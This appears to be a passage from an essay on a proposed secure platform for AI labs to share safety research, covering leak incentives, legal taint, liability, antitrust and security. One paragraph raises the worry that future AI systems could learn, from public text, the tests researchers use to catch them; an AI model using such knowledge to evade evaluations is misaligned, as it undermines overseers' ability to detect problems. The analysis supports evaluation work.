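The most damaging objection to porby's platform is the expectation that large organisations would post only what they were willing to publish anyway. Suppose a company thinks that comments from a restricted circle would save it one month of work, and that a rival who learned the finding would catch up by three months. If no rival is in the circle and the chance of a leak is 10%, the expected loss is 0.3 months, which is less than the month saved, so sharing is worthwhile. If a rival's researchers are in the circle, the company loses three months even if nobody leaks. Better security can reduce the risk of leaks, but it doesn't remove a company's reason to withhold findings from a circle that includes its competitors.

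A company loses almost nothing by sharing a finding with no commercial value, but there is also almost no reward for the effort. In porby's example, the employee's colleagues were partly supportive, but the company gained nothing from a release and saw some risk in it.

Recent events suggest that outside pressure matters more than technology. METR's access to Anthropic required company hardware, office space and a contract, all of which were available years earlier. The access came a few weeks after a series of incidents with AI agents and the signing of the White House Accord. OpenAI presented its own agreements partly as a way to meet its commitments under the accord, and ITPro reports that political pressure forced OpenAI to act. The timing alone doesn't prove that pressure was the cause, since the companies were also building more dangerous models by then and had more reason to want outside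 checks.

A secure platform might remove an obstacle to sharing for nonprofits that keep their research secret mainly because they fear it could cause harm. But most of them can't supply what outsiders want most from the companies, such as information about failures discovered in unreleased models.

### Readers who work for rivals

A researcher who signs a confidentiality contract can expose their employer to accusations of trade secret theft. Suppose an Anthropic researcher reads a secret OpenAI finding on a shared platform, and Anthropic releases something similar a year later. OpenAI might accuse Anthropic of stealing the finding, and Anthropic would have to show that its team had reached the idea independently. Lawyers would call the researcher "tainted". To avoid this risk, a company may forbid its staff to read the platform, and porby noted that this could keep out people who wanted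 to take part.

Access logs would help by showing that a researcher never opened the file in question. A tool that only checks whether two projects overlap would help more, since neither side would read the other's work. But a researcher who has to understand a finding to build on it can't avoid being tainted by it, however secure the platform is.

Testing a rival's model creates a different legal risk. Ehsan quotes Elon Musk's remark that a company's liability "would be enormous" if it released a model after a competitor had warned it of a danger. The warning would be written evidence that the company knew of the danger. An enclave would not remove this risk, because a useful test has to report its result, and even a single word, "fail", would be a warning. Ehsan argues for a mandatory scheme partly because companies would have less reason to avoid being warned if they all had to accept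 such tests.

Evaluators may also have to reveal what they have seen. *Incumbent Advantage*, a blog post critical of the companies' safety campaign, reports that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) plans to compel testimony from METR in its investigation of AI companies. A private promise of secrecy doesn't normally override such a demand. Structured access would limit what evaluators could disclose, because they can't hand over files they never received, though they could still have to describe what they remember.

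### Antitrust law

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition, so companies may hesitate to discuss their research with each other. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google need no antitrust waiver to cooperate on safety, and points out that airlines already do this (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026).

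Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff evidently saw more of a risk. They proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to take their data. In September, a person familiar with the bill said that Congress had added it to the annual defence bill, but Claims Journal gave any AI proposal a slim chance of passing that year.

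Both views can be right, because they apply to different kinds of sharing. Telling a rival that a safety method failed is unlikely to reduce competition, so Lehane's position is reasonable for most warnings and test results. Sharing plans is riskier. Groups avoid the most duplication when they divide the possible approaches among themselves, but a regulator might see such an agreement between competing companies as a promise not to compete. Alignment methods can also improve products, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did, so calling the agreement safety research would not settle whether it limits competition.

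American antitrust law already gives joint research some protection. Since 1984, companies that notify the government of a joint research venture have been liable only for the actual damage it causes, rather than the usual three times that amount. The proposed exemption would go further and might reassure lawyers who advise against even harmless conversations. Lawyers are more likely to give such advice when regulators are suspicious. According to *Incumbent Advantage*, the chairman of the FTC, which helps enforce antitrust law, has publicly described the companies' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors.

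A better tool could reduce the legal risk a little. Two companies that compare encrypted project lists would learn less about each other's products than if they exchanged the lists openly. But the law also applies to what they agree to do afterwards, and encryption doesn't change that. Nonprofits and universities face much less of this risk, since they rarely compete to sell anything.

### Technical security

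A better tool would address the security obstacle most directly, but porby didn't think the platform needed exceptional protection. It was meant for alignment work that overlapped slightly with capabilities, and a company could get the secrets more easily by hiring a senior researcher from a rival than by breaking in. This reasoning is sensible for mild hazards, but a platform that held one of the rare findings with a large *c* would be a more attractive target, and the recent attacks on enclaves would then matter a great deal.

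Keeping research off the public internet may also keep it out of the training data of future AI systems. A commenter on the proposal worried that these systems will train on everything online, including descriptions of the tests that researchers use to catch them, and suggested an encrypted or even a paper library. porby thought that keeping such material out of training data would take little effort and was worthwhile, but not if it made the platform much harder to use. Anyone who later discusses the material in public can undo the protection, so it works better for a new test than for one that people already know about.

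The working arrangements protect companies with fairly ordinary measures. METR's staff at Anthropic use the company's own hardware, which makes it easier for Anthropic to control its files but gives METR little protection if it wants to hide a test from Anthropic. A secure enclave on a third party's premises could help keep the test hidden, but it would not give METR access to the design of Anthropic's models.
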